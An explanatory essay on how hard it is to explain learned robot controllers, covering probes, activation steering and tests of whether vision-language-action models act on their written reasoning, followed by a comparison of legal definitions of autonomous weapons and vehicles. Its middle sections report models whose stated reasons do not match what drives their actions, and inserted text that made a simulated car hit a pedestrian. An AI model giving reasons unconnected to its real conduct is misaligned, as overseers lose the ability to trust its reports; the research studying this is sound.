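So behaviour can establish, to a high probability, that a robot pursues a particular goal across a stated range of situations, but not that it reaches the goal by comparing options. To establish that, the observer has to change something inside the controller. In the planning robot, she can find the stored time for the gap and raise it from 20 seconds to 60. If the robot then takes the route along the wall, although nothing in the room has changed, its choice depended on a prediction of what each route would lead to. To do the same with the trained robot, she would first have to find such a prediction in the network, if there is one.

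## Why learned controllers are hard to explain

An inspector can raise the planning robot's stored time for the gap because a programmer gave that number a name and a place in memory. The programmer did the same for the robot's goal, and the rule-based robot's three rules are just as easy to find.

Larger robots can keep this advantage if engineers build them from separate parts. Gammelli and colleagues describe such a robot as a graph, in which each component receives outputs from others and passes on its own. If such a drone hits a tree, an investigator can read the messages between components to find out whether the detector missed the tree, the map had it in the wrong place or the planner chose a path through it. Traditional robots also contain explicit models of how their bodies move. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action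 Models* that methods for interpreting vision-language-action models fall far short of this.

### From camera picture to gripper

DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model for robot arms, illustrates what people can and can't read in a learned controller. The table follows the descriptions in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) and *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

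| Step | What happens | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cameras, one of them on the wrist, take pictures, and the user gives an instruction | The pictures and the instruction |
| 2 | A vision network converts the pictures into lists of numbers | Numbers without labels |
| 3 | A language network processes these lists together with the instruction | Numbers without labels |
| 4 | The language network writes a short text about the scene and the next movement | The text |
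| 5 | It produces ten movements at once, each with three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper | The movements, but not what led to them |

After the ten movements, the model starts again with new pictures and a new text. In one simulated run, the instruction was to turn on the stove. The text gave the correct locations of the stove and its knob, and ended with a plan to turn the knob.

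This text looks like the goal in the planning robot's memory. The planning robot's program computes every route from that goal, but in DeepThinkVLA the pictures and the instruction also reach the last step directly, so the text may determine the movements, influence them a little or make no difference.

Other models don't write any text. OpenVLA and a version of π0 set aside some rarely used entries in a language model's vocabulary to stand for movements. They generate a movement much as a chatbot generates its next word. Everything between the instruction and the movement is unlabelled numbers.

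### Sources of the difficulty

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reached a result. Its owner may keep it secret, the people it affects may be unable to read code, or it may work on a scale and in a way that even experts can't follow. A regulator can order disclosure and hire someone to read the code, but neither helps with the scale of machine learning. DeepThinkVLA, for example, has about 2.9 billion adjustable numbers, which would take 92 years to read at one per second.

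A model can also be partly secret. Anyone can download the numbers that make up Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models, but the training data are proprietary. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore had to test the models in a simulator that looked unlike that data, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to real roads.

A small network can be hard to read too, because a concept may be spread over several units. Suppose two units in the trained cleaning robot's network respond like this:

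| What is ahead | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dock | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Only a chair | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Neither unit detects the dock on its own, and unit 1 responds more strongly to the chair than to the dock. But 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2 equals 1 whenever the dock is ahead, and 0 when there is only a chair. An observer who knows this combination can therefore tell whether the dock is ahead. A real network may have thousands of units, and nobody has a list of the concepts to look for.

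Training makes learned controllers harder to explain because it usually rewards results, regardless of how the controller reached them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that developers of driving models usually train the written reasoning only through its effect on the final action. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving scenes. The later version often predicted the car's path better even when its reasoning was no better, or when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene.

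Different internal procedures can also give the same result. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several driving agents on real traffic recordings. Most received camera images and text stating the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal. The table shows how well the agents planned the next three seconds, on a scale up to 100.

| Agent | Score against the recorded drive |
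|---|---|
| Images, text and written reasoning | 92.56 |
| Images and text, no reasoning | 92.58 |
| Text only, no images or reasoning | 92.92 |
| Images and reasoning, no text | 54.56 |

An agent that couldn't see the road did as well as one that could. This makes sense because a car that carries on much as before will usually be near the right place three seconds later. But someone who saw only the first agent's score and its sensible remarks about traffic lights would naturally assume it was using its cameras.

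### Explanations computed afterwards

A common remedy is to compute an explanation after the robot has acted. To explain why the trained cleaning robot turned left, an engineer can divide its camera picture into 100 patches, cover each in turn with grey, and record how much the wheel speeds change. Suppose covering a chair leg changes the difference between the wheel speeds by eight centimetres per second, while covering any other patch changes it by less than one. The engineer colours the leg red on the picture to make a saliency map, which suggests that the robot turned because of the chair.

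The map shows which part of the picture mattered, but not which feature of it the network responded to. Any dark vertical edge might have had the same effect. The robot may also be reacting to the grey patch itself, which is new to the picture. If the dock and the wall behind it give the network the same information, covering either one alone may change nothing, and the map would then leave both uncoloured even though the robot depends on them.

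Engineers can instead fit a simple formula to the robot's responses to pictures very similar to the original. The formula can predict those responses well and still describe a different process from the one the robot uses, just as a tide table predicts the water level without including the moon's gravity.

In language networks, attention, the weights with which the network draws on earlier parts of its input and output, can be a misleading measure of influence. When one of Song and colleagues' agents produced its driving plan, about 19% of the attention in the final layer went to its written reasoning and less than 2% to the images. The low figure for images fits the agents' success without cameras, but the higher figure for reasoning does not show that the reasoning had much influence on the plan. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in a closely related agent's reasoning with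 an incompatible one from another scene, the score only fell from 92.56 to 92.39.

### Reasoning written before the action

If a robot writes down its reasons before moving, such reconstructions seem unnecessary. Foutter and colleagues distinguish two qualities people may want in this text. It is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the robot actually selects its action. An unfaithful explanation may give a plausible reason for the behaviour without naming its cause.

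An observer can compare a robot's written plan with the physical outcome of its movements. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between them a "faithfulness gap". But a match doesn't show that the plan guided the movements, because both may come from the same picture without either affecting the other. To find out whether the plan has an effect, an experimenter has to change its text and keep everything else the same.

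Nguyen and colleagues did this with driving models in a simulator. One model, ORION, seemed to drive in close agreement with its text. At low speeds, when the text called for acceleration, the driving matched it 96.5% of the time. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. In 81.9% of the steps, the planned distance over three seconds became shorter, by 44 centimetres on average.

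ORION's text affected its driving, but apparently not through its meaning, so the model doesn't seem to act on the reasons it gives. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and an average of 43 centimetres. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the average to 85 centimetres.

Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. Its driving matched its text less often, partly because the car slowed down early and the text still called for braking when the car was already crawling. But its driving responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 35 centimetres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 8 centimetres. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting a text about a car ahead, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than usual after about six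 seconds. As a control, they removed the model's own text and put it back, and the planned path did not change.

These effects would probably be smaller on real roads, since a model may rely more on its text when it has trouble interpreting an unfamiliar simulator. They also show that faithful reasoning can be dangerous. When the inserted text said that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped without that text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

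If a model's written reasoning influences its driving, correcting the reasoning should improve the driving. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, while Alpamayo 1.5 was still writing, whether its reasoning would be correct. If not, the separate model steered Alpamayo's choice of words. This raised the share of texts that another AI model judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 simulated drives where Alpamayo had strayed furthest from the recorded path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

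### Two results on one robot arm

Karnik and colleagues tried the same remedy on DeepThinkVLA, in simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The model's statements about whether it was holding something went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, but its success rate at the tasks stayed at about 78%. The corrections did change some outcomes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

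They then replaced the text altogether in 100 further episodes.

| Text the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning with the intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. There were too few episodes to rule out an effect of up to about ten percentage points, but a robot that acted on its text should have done far worse when the text was an instruction to let go.

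Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the gripper's movement. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way in only 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. This evidence is weaker, because the gripper may have needed more than ten movements to reach the object, or may already have been holding it.

Trinh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in the same model. They changed the name of the object in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In half of the runs with the wrong instruction, DeepThinkVLA reasoned from it as usual. In the other half, it received the reasoning text it would have written for the correct instruction. When the model reasoned from the wrong instruction, its success rate was 85.8 percentage points lower than with everything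 intact. Supplying the correct text restored 47.8 of those points.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the network uses its written reasoning mainly when it needs to. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks set in the same scene, so the images didn't show which one the user wanted. After they changed the instruction, only the reasoning still named the right goal. In Karnik and colleagues' runs, the instruction was correct, and the model usually didn't need the reasoning.

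This doesn't explain everything, because Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct. Karnik and colleagues found no such drop when they altered object names, but they used a wider mix of tasks, and in many of them the scene shows what to do. The same model's text may affect its movements in some tasks but not others, so an inspector would have to repeat the test for the tasks she cares about.

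Training a model to be more consistent doesn't remove the need for such tests. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a critic that checked whether the scene, the reasoning and the planned path were consistent with one another. On German roads, 61.4% of the model's responses were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only on the accuracy of its path. But they acknowledge that a model can produce perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its actions in some other way.

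They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of real roads. Their model's reasoning and path were both right for the hazard in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. With one response per picture, that is about five pictures compared with three, and such a small difference is weak evidence that one model is better. The low scores are stronger evidence that both models do badly, although the artificial pictures may have made the task harder than a real emergency.

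### Finding a plan inside a network

An observer can instead ignore what the robot writes and look for goals and plans in its internal numbers. The most detailed success so far comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays a version in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable.

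The agent was a three-layer network that had learned from reward over 250 million moves, without being given a planner or a model of the game. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this type solved more puzzles when they had extra time before the first move. This suggested planning, but some other learned trick might have had the same effect.

Bush and colleagues wanted evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first guessed what a plan might consist of. For each square, the agent might represent the direction from which it will next step onto the square, or that it never will. It might also represent the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, or that it never will.

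They tested this guess with linear probes, which look for weighted combinations of units like the one that revealed the dock. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square of the board. If g is this list of numbers, the probe gives each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never) the score

score of k = wₖ · g

The dot means multiplying each number in g by the matching weight in wₖ and adding the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it can't do much planning itself. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. These probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes that used only the visible board, so the information about the future came from the agent's own processing.

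When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the agent started with an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and built a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five moves in each of 1,000 games. Its network kept running, and the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was improving its plan.

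All this might still be a by-product that has no influence on the moves. To test that, they built puzzles with a short way and a long way to the goal. The agent normally took the short way. They then changed its internal numbers by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

new g = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" along the short path and, at the start of the long path, the weights for the direction that led into it. This is much like marking squares as occupied in the planning robot's map. They counted a trial as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long path. The agent had a choice of paths for itself in one set of 200 puzzles and a choice of routes for a box in another set.

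| What was changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes sent the agent the long way too, and their success varied greatly from one set of weights to another. But the meaningful changes worked much better, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the internal plan changed to fit the new route. They also tracked the agent over its first 50 million training moves and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage when the probes could detect its plans.

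This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is less direct and comes mostly from examples in which it seems to abandon a bad route. The experiment also doesn't isolate a goal. The plans lead to the targets, but nobody found a part of the network that represents "boxes on targets" and could be changed to represent a different goal.

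The method requires a good guess about what to look for. Guessing is easy in Sokoban because the whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and the network's layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Someone studying a robot arm would first have to work out what to look for in place of squares and arrows.

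### Steering a robot arm from inside

Work on vision-language-action models has mostly begun with simpler concepts, such as speed and height. Each unit that Häon and colleagues studied adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's output. Because these models are built on language models, the researchers could convert each list into the words it makes more likely. If "slow" and similar words rank highest, the unit may relate to slowness. Many units still had recognisable meanings, although the models had been trained to produce only movements.

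They then activated chosen groups of units while a simulated robot worked. Groups linked to "fast" produced movements about 28% larger on average than groups linked to "slow". On a real robot arm, activating the "low" group made the robot carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and activating the "slow" group made it move a toy seal more slowly. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference, perhaps because the robot already moved high and fast. Adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the units.

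So these units influence how the arm moves, roughly as their words suggest, but slowness is a way of moving, not a goal or a plan. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a unit's meaning can change from one task or model to another. An inspector therefore couldn't use one list of meanings for every robot.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, more than 99% of the time, probes could recover what an instruction referred to, and concludes that the problem arose later, on the way to the action. So a robot may reach for the wrong cup even when its network represents the right one.

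A more recent paper, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), examines that later stage, where internal numbers are turned into movements, in two current models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. One of its methods is activation patching, which copies numbers from one run into another to see whether the output changes. If a robot told to pick up the spoon reached for the cup after receiving numbers from a "pick up the cup" run, those numbers would be carrying the instruction. According to the paper, nobody had previously studied systematically how such models process changes in their instructions.

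### Whether tests are enough

The philosopher Alex John London doubts that explanation deserves so much effort. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use. Doctors who relied on plausible theories about mechanisms, however, have often recommended treatments that did no good. London therefore thinks it matters more to test carefully how accurate a system is for a particular use than to explain how it works.

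The argument has some force when applied to robots. An owner whose cleaning robot has docked safely in hundreds of homes has better grounds for trusting it than one who has only read a convincing paragraph about its intentions, like those ORION produced. The UN text on autonomous weapons no longer includes explainability, so it matters what tests can establish without it.

But tests only cover situations that somebody thought of or that happened to come up. The agents in the CoinRun game had an excellent record until someone moved the coin. Song and colleagues' agent without cameras also scored well, but nobody would let it drive, because it would obviously run into a stopped lorry. The agent that has cameras but barely uses them is more worrying, because its score and equipment both look fine. A tester who knows what a controller depends on can tell where it is likely to fail.

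London could fairly answer that Song and colleagues exposed this agent by testing it, for instance by replacing its camera images with contradictory ones. Explanations also need testing, and their main practical use may be to suggest better tests. However, London's argument is about when to trust a system. Someone deciding whether a robot meets a definition of autonomy based on decisions has to consider its internal workings, because the definition is about them.

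IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, tries to make such demands measurable. It defines transparency levels from 0 (none) up to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require things like clear documentation and training material. At higher levels, a user can ask the robot why it just did something or what it would do in a particular situation. The standard doesn't prescribe one level for every robot, so a buyer or regulator still has to choose one.

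The planning robot could answer both questions easily. It could display its goal and the routes it rejected, or run its search on an imaginary map. A trained robot with a language model attached could also give fluent answers, and an assessor who checked only that it answered might give it the same level. The assessor should also change the reason the robot gives and see whether its behaviour changes too.

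### What an inspector can check today

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the trained cleaning robot composes and selects routes. She could copy the Sokoban study by dividing the floor into squares, recording a few thousand runs, and training probes on the network's activations to predict which squares the robot will cross. If these probes do much better than probes trained only on the camera image, she can add the probe weights for "never" to the activations for the squares in the gap and see whether the robot goes along the wall.

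If it does, she has good evidence of a plan that affects behaviour. If it doesn't, she has learned much less, because the network may represent routes in a form she didn't think of. The table shows what similar checks can establish for other requirements.

| What a definition may require | What an inspector can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Following an assigned goal | Whether a changed instruction changes the behaviour, and which internal numbers carry the change | Whether the network represents a goal or has learned separate responses to many instructions |
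| Composing courses of action | Whether probes can read future movements from the network | Plans in a form that nobody has guessed |
| Selecting by predicted results | Whether changing a represented route makes the robot choose another | Whether it compared the routes or merely replaced one with another |
| Acting on stated reasons | Whether changing the written reasoning changes the movement as its meaning suggests | Tasks and surroundings that she hasn't tested |
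| Learning | Whether the network's numbers change during use, and whether its behaviour improves as a result | Very little, if she has full access |
| Selecting or forming its own goals | No established method | Almost everything |

Learning is the easiest to check because the inspector only needs to compare the numbers before and after, not interpret them. She can also check for planning in small networks in simple surroundings. For current vision-language-action models, she can find out whether particular words or internal features affect the movements, but she can't yet read off a complete plan. A robot's own goals are harder still to check, because she would have to find at least two in the network, and the Sokoban study didn't isolate even one.

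## Which definitions lawmakers and standards bodies chose

If a law covered only robots with goals of their own, an inspector would not know how to check whether it applied. Most official bodies have avoided this problem by defining autonomy by what a machine does without a person. In the debate over weapons, however, two governments wanted the definition to require much more.

Three weapons are enough to compare the official texts. The first is a landmine that explodes when someone steps on it. The second is a loitering munition that flies to an area, searches for tanks with a trained target recogniser and dives on one without a person's approval. The third is a drone whose pilot flies it by radio, picks the target and fires.

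### The American directive

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. The definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. The department dropped the word "human" when it revised the directive in January 2023, but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Sari was still citing the 2023 version in August 2026, so the wording appears not to have changed since the revision.

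The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, learning or goals. It fits Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980 that searches for incoming threats, tracks them and shoots without operator input. The United States clarified in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that the definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises while they work.

Semi-autonomous weapons are a separate category that can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they include "fire and forget" missiles, which use autonomous functions to reach a target that a person has identified.

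The same weapon can be semi-autonomous in one use and autonomous in another. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. It is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a particular tank, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find one. An engineer who took the missile apart could not classify it without also knowing how the operator meant to use it.

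Read literally, the definition might also cover landmines, since a mine attacks without further intervention. The department avoided the question by exempting mines from the directive.

### British and Chinese definitions

The British Ministry of Defence set a much higher standard. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action from several alternatives. It classed a machine that followed predefined rules as merely automated. A commander could tell an autonomous aircraft to keep a bridge open, and leave it to work out whether that meant watching the road, warning someone or attacking.

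None of the three weapons can do this, and in 2017 no other weapon could either. A House of Lords committee complained in *AI in the UK* (2018) that the definition was clearly different from those of most other governments and limited Britain's part in the international debate. The definition was also convenient for the government, which could promise never to build fully autonomous weapons while still being free to buy weapons that other countries called autonomous.

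British representatives also interpreted "select" strictly. According to Sari, they told the UN experts in 2018 that a system like Phalanx can detect a target from parameters someone has set, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

The British definition is no longer used much. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), another House of Lords committee was surprised that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one. The government declined, but in September 2026 it welcomed a UN report containing a much less demanding definition.

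The complaint that the British definition describes no existing weapon may also weaken. An engineer could now connect a language model to a drone and give it the order about the bridge. If the drone acted sensibly, people would disagree about whether it had understood the order, and the doctrine contained no test to settle that.

China's definition was narrower still. In a position paper for the UN experts in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, and it kills regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth is evolution, meaning the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

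An ordinary landmine, the simplest of the three weapons, fits this description best. It can kill, runs without human control, can't be called off by radio and explodes under anyone who steps on it. It lacks only the ability to learn. The loitering munition fits less well because it looks for tanks in particular. Its makers may also have given it an abort command, and if they fixed its recognition software before delivery, it doesn't learn either.

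A government could support a ban on weapons with all five characteristics without giving up any weapon it owned. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds similar leeway in China's more recent position. China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which requires prior agreement on definitions and scope. This position leaves room for autonomous weapons under human supervision.

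### The UN experts and the word "identify"

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has worked on the subject for years without a definition. The United States had thought a definition unnecessary because the law of war applies to every weapon, but it came to believe that delegations disagreed about outcomes partly because they had different weapons in mind.

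From 2024, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes an early version, and Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) quotes the one delegations discussed in September 2025. The next version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December, and Sari quotes one from June 2026.

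| Version | What the weapon does | Who must not intervene | Does it matter what people chose beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "a human user" | Not mentioned |
| September 2025 | "select and engage" | "a human user" | Not mentioned |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operator" | Setting the parameters of the target does not exclude the weapon |
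| June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operating the system" | Choosing the specific target or group of targets excludes it |

Each verb adds a condition, so adding "identify" could only narrow the definition. Delegations also discovered in September 2025 that they meant different things by "identify". Suppose an officer tells the loitering munition to look for a certain model of tank, and it later recognises one in a valley. If identifying means recognising something that fits a description, the munition identified the tank. If it means drawing up the description, the officer did that, so the munition isn't an autonomous weapon.

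The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as quoted by Varella, objected that on the second reading every such weapon might need "the ability to pre-set their own target profile". This was the military version of the disagreement over whether a robot's goals can be assigned or must be its own. A weapon that drew up its own target profile would be deciding what kind of thing to attack, and Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons don't do this. On this narrower reading, the group's definition would have covered hardly any weapons.

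On the last day of that session, the chair proposed wording from the ICRC that kept the word "identify" but explained it. The December draft therefore added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The chair then presented the revised text to observers in an online meeting in January (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

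In March 2026 the draft gained an exception for cases in which people choose the specific target themselves. By June the exception also covered a "group of targets". If "all tanks in the valley" is a group, the officer who sends out the munition has chosen it, and the exception would cover the weapons that the definition was meant to describe.

Countries also disagreed about the word "lethal". Varella lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that wanted to keep it, while Brazil, Norway and many others thought that lethality describes a weapon's effects, not its autonomy. The December draft kept the word but removed most of its limiting effect, because a weapon that can also be used just to damage things or injure people still counts as lethal.

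### Paragraph 25

In August 2026 the ICRC urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition, by then paragraph 25 of the group's draft report. The chair was still circulating new suggestions for the definition on 31 August, the first day of the final session, according to documents listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The group adopted the report by consensus at the end of that week.

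The adopted paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of". In a formal session shortly before the adoption, the chair explained for the record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that these three words "govern the whole of what follows". A weapon's classification doesn't depend on what it was designed to do or on its primary function. Some delegations had proposed wording based on those criteria, but the group didn't adopt it.

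The chair also explained the paragraph's exception for a "specific group of targets". He said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception doesn't cover a category of targets if the weapon itself determines which members of the category to identify, select and engage. It therefore applies if the officer sends the munition after six tanks that she has seen parked at a bridge, but not if she sends it after any tank in the valley.

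The distinction is sensible, but a witness couldn't draw it, because the munition would dive on a tank at the bridge in the same way under either order.

The emphasis on capability helps classify a drone that a pilot may fly by hand for months while software that could choose targets is on board but unused. Under a capability definition, the drone is an autonomous weapon the whole time, even if its owner promises to leave the software switched off. Testers could establish the capability on a firing range if the owner gave them access to the drone.

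The exception is harder to reconcile with this, because it depends on what people did before a particular attack, not on what the weapon can do. The chair asked delegations to read the sentences together and consistently, but that doesn't settle how to classify a fully capable weapon when someone uses it against one tank she has picked out. The United States would call it semi-autonomous in that case. Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, so governments may well argue about this again.

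### What the final report left out

The draft that the ICRC defended in August was more useful to someone who wants to know how a weapon works. Its paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that the final report mentions none of the four. The group also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it narrowed the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict.

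Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that states had substantially diluted three years of work in the last hours.

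Part of the idea survived. Presenting the report, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Under that requirement, an officer would have to know how often the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank in fog, but not how its recogniser tells them apart.

A strict requirement for explainability might have ruled out many trained recognisers, because nobody can yet explain most trained networks in much detail. If the requirement were lax, a plausible paragraph of text might have satisfied it. The loss of traceability matters more, because records of who chose a target are much easier to produce than an explanation of a neural network.

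The report isn't binding. In November 2026, a conference of the convention's members gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. They are to recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for the month before. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

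### Driving levels

SAE International's *J3016* avoids the word "autonomous" because the word suggests self-governance. Its levels describe how a person and a driving system share the driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing the destination isn't part of that task, so even a level 5 car needn't choose where it goes.

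At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At level 3 the system does the whole task under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system can bring the car to safety by itself if something goes wrong, and a level 5 system can do so wherever a human could drive. The levels are useful in practice because they define what the person in the car still has to do, including whether she must watch the road.

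If someone steers a car from an office, *J3016* treats her as a remote driver and doesn't count what she does as automation. The empty driver's seat therefore wouldn't raise the car's automation level.

SAE International bases a car's automation level on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, whereas the chair of the UN experts in Geneva said that a weapon's design purpose doesn't matter. Both choices seem reasonable. A carmaker has to tell its customers how to use the car, and a court can hold it to what it tells them, but a government that buys weapons has good reasons to describe them as less autonomous than they are.

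### Inference in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which covers products from chatbots to medical devices, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, so classifying it as AI doesn't require finding a stored goal. "Varying levels of autonomy" describes behaviour, while "infers" concerns how the system arrives at its output.

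The European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the definition's autonomy condition as excluding only systems that work entirely under manual human control. A program counts as having some independence even if a person types in every input, as long as the person doesn't also dictate the output.

Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". A system infers if it learned from data how to produce its outputs or if it reasons from knowledge that people encoded, but not if it only carries out rules that people wrote for every operation. The Commission also excludes some basic statistical methods and classical heuristics. Its examples of classical heuristics include a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula.

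Under this definition, the trained cleaning robot is an AI system and the rule-based one isn't, as one would expect. Oddly, the planning robot might also fall outside the definition because it works rather like the chess program, even though it chooses between courses of action more plainly than the other two. A lawyer could argue that the definition covers it because it reasons from a map, which is a form of encoded knowledge. The Commission acknowledges that nobody can apply the definition mechanically or draw up a complete list.

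The Act seems to have this result because legislators wanted to regulate software whose behaviour its own developers can't fully foresee, but not ordinary software such as spreadsheets. For that purpose, how a system got its rules may matter more than whether it compares options.

### The three weapons compared

None of these texts applies to all three weapons as it stands. The AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military use, and *J3016* concerns road vehicles. The table ignores both limits to compare the wording.

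| Text | Landmine | Loitering munition looking for tanks | Remotely flown drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Outside, because mines are on the list of exclusions | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| British doctrine of 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China's list of 2018 | Outside, because it doesn't learn | Outside, because it picks out tanks and its recogniser no longer learns | Outside, because a person controls it |
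| UN report of 2026 | Outside, on the usual reading | Autonomous, unless the attackers chose specific tanks | Outside, unless it can also choose targets itself |
| SAE levels, with flying in place of driving | No driving task to grade | Highly automated | Not automated, because the pilot is a remote driver |
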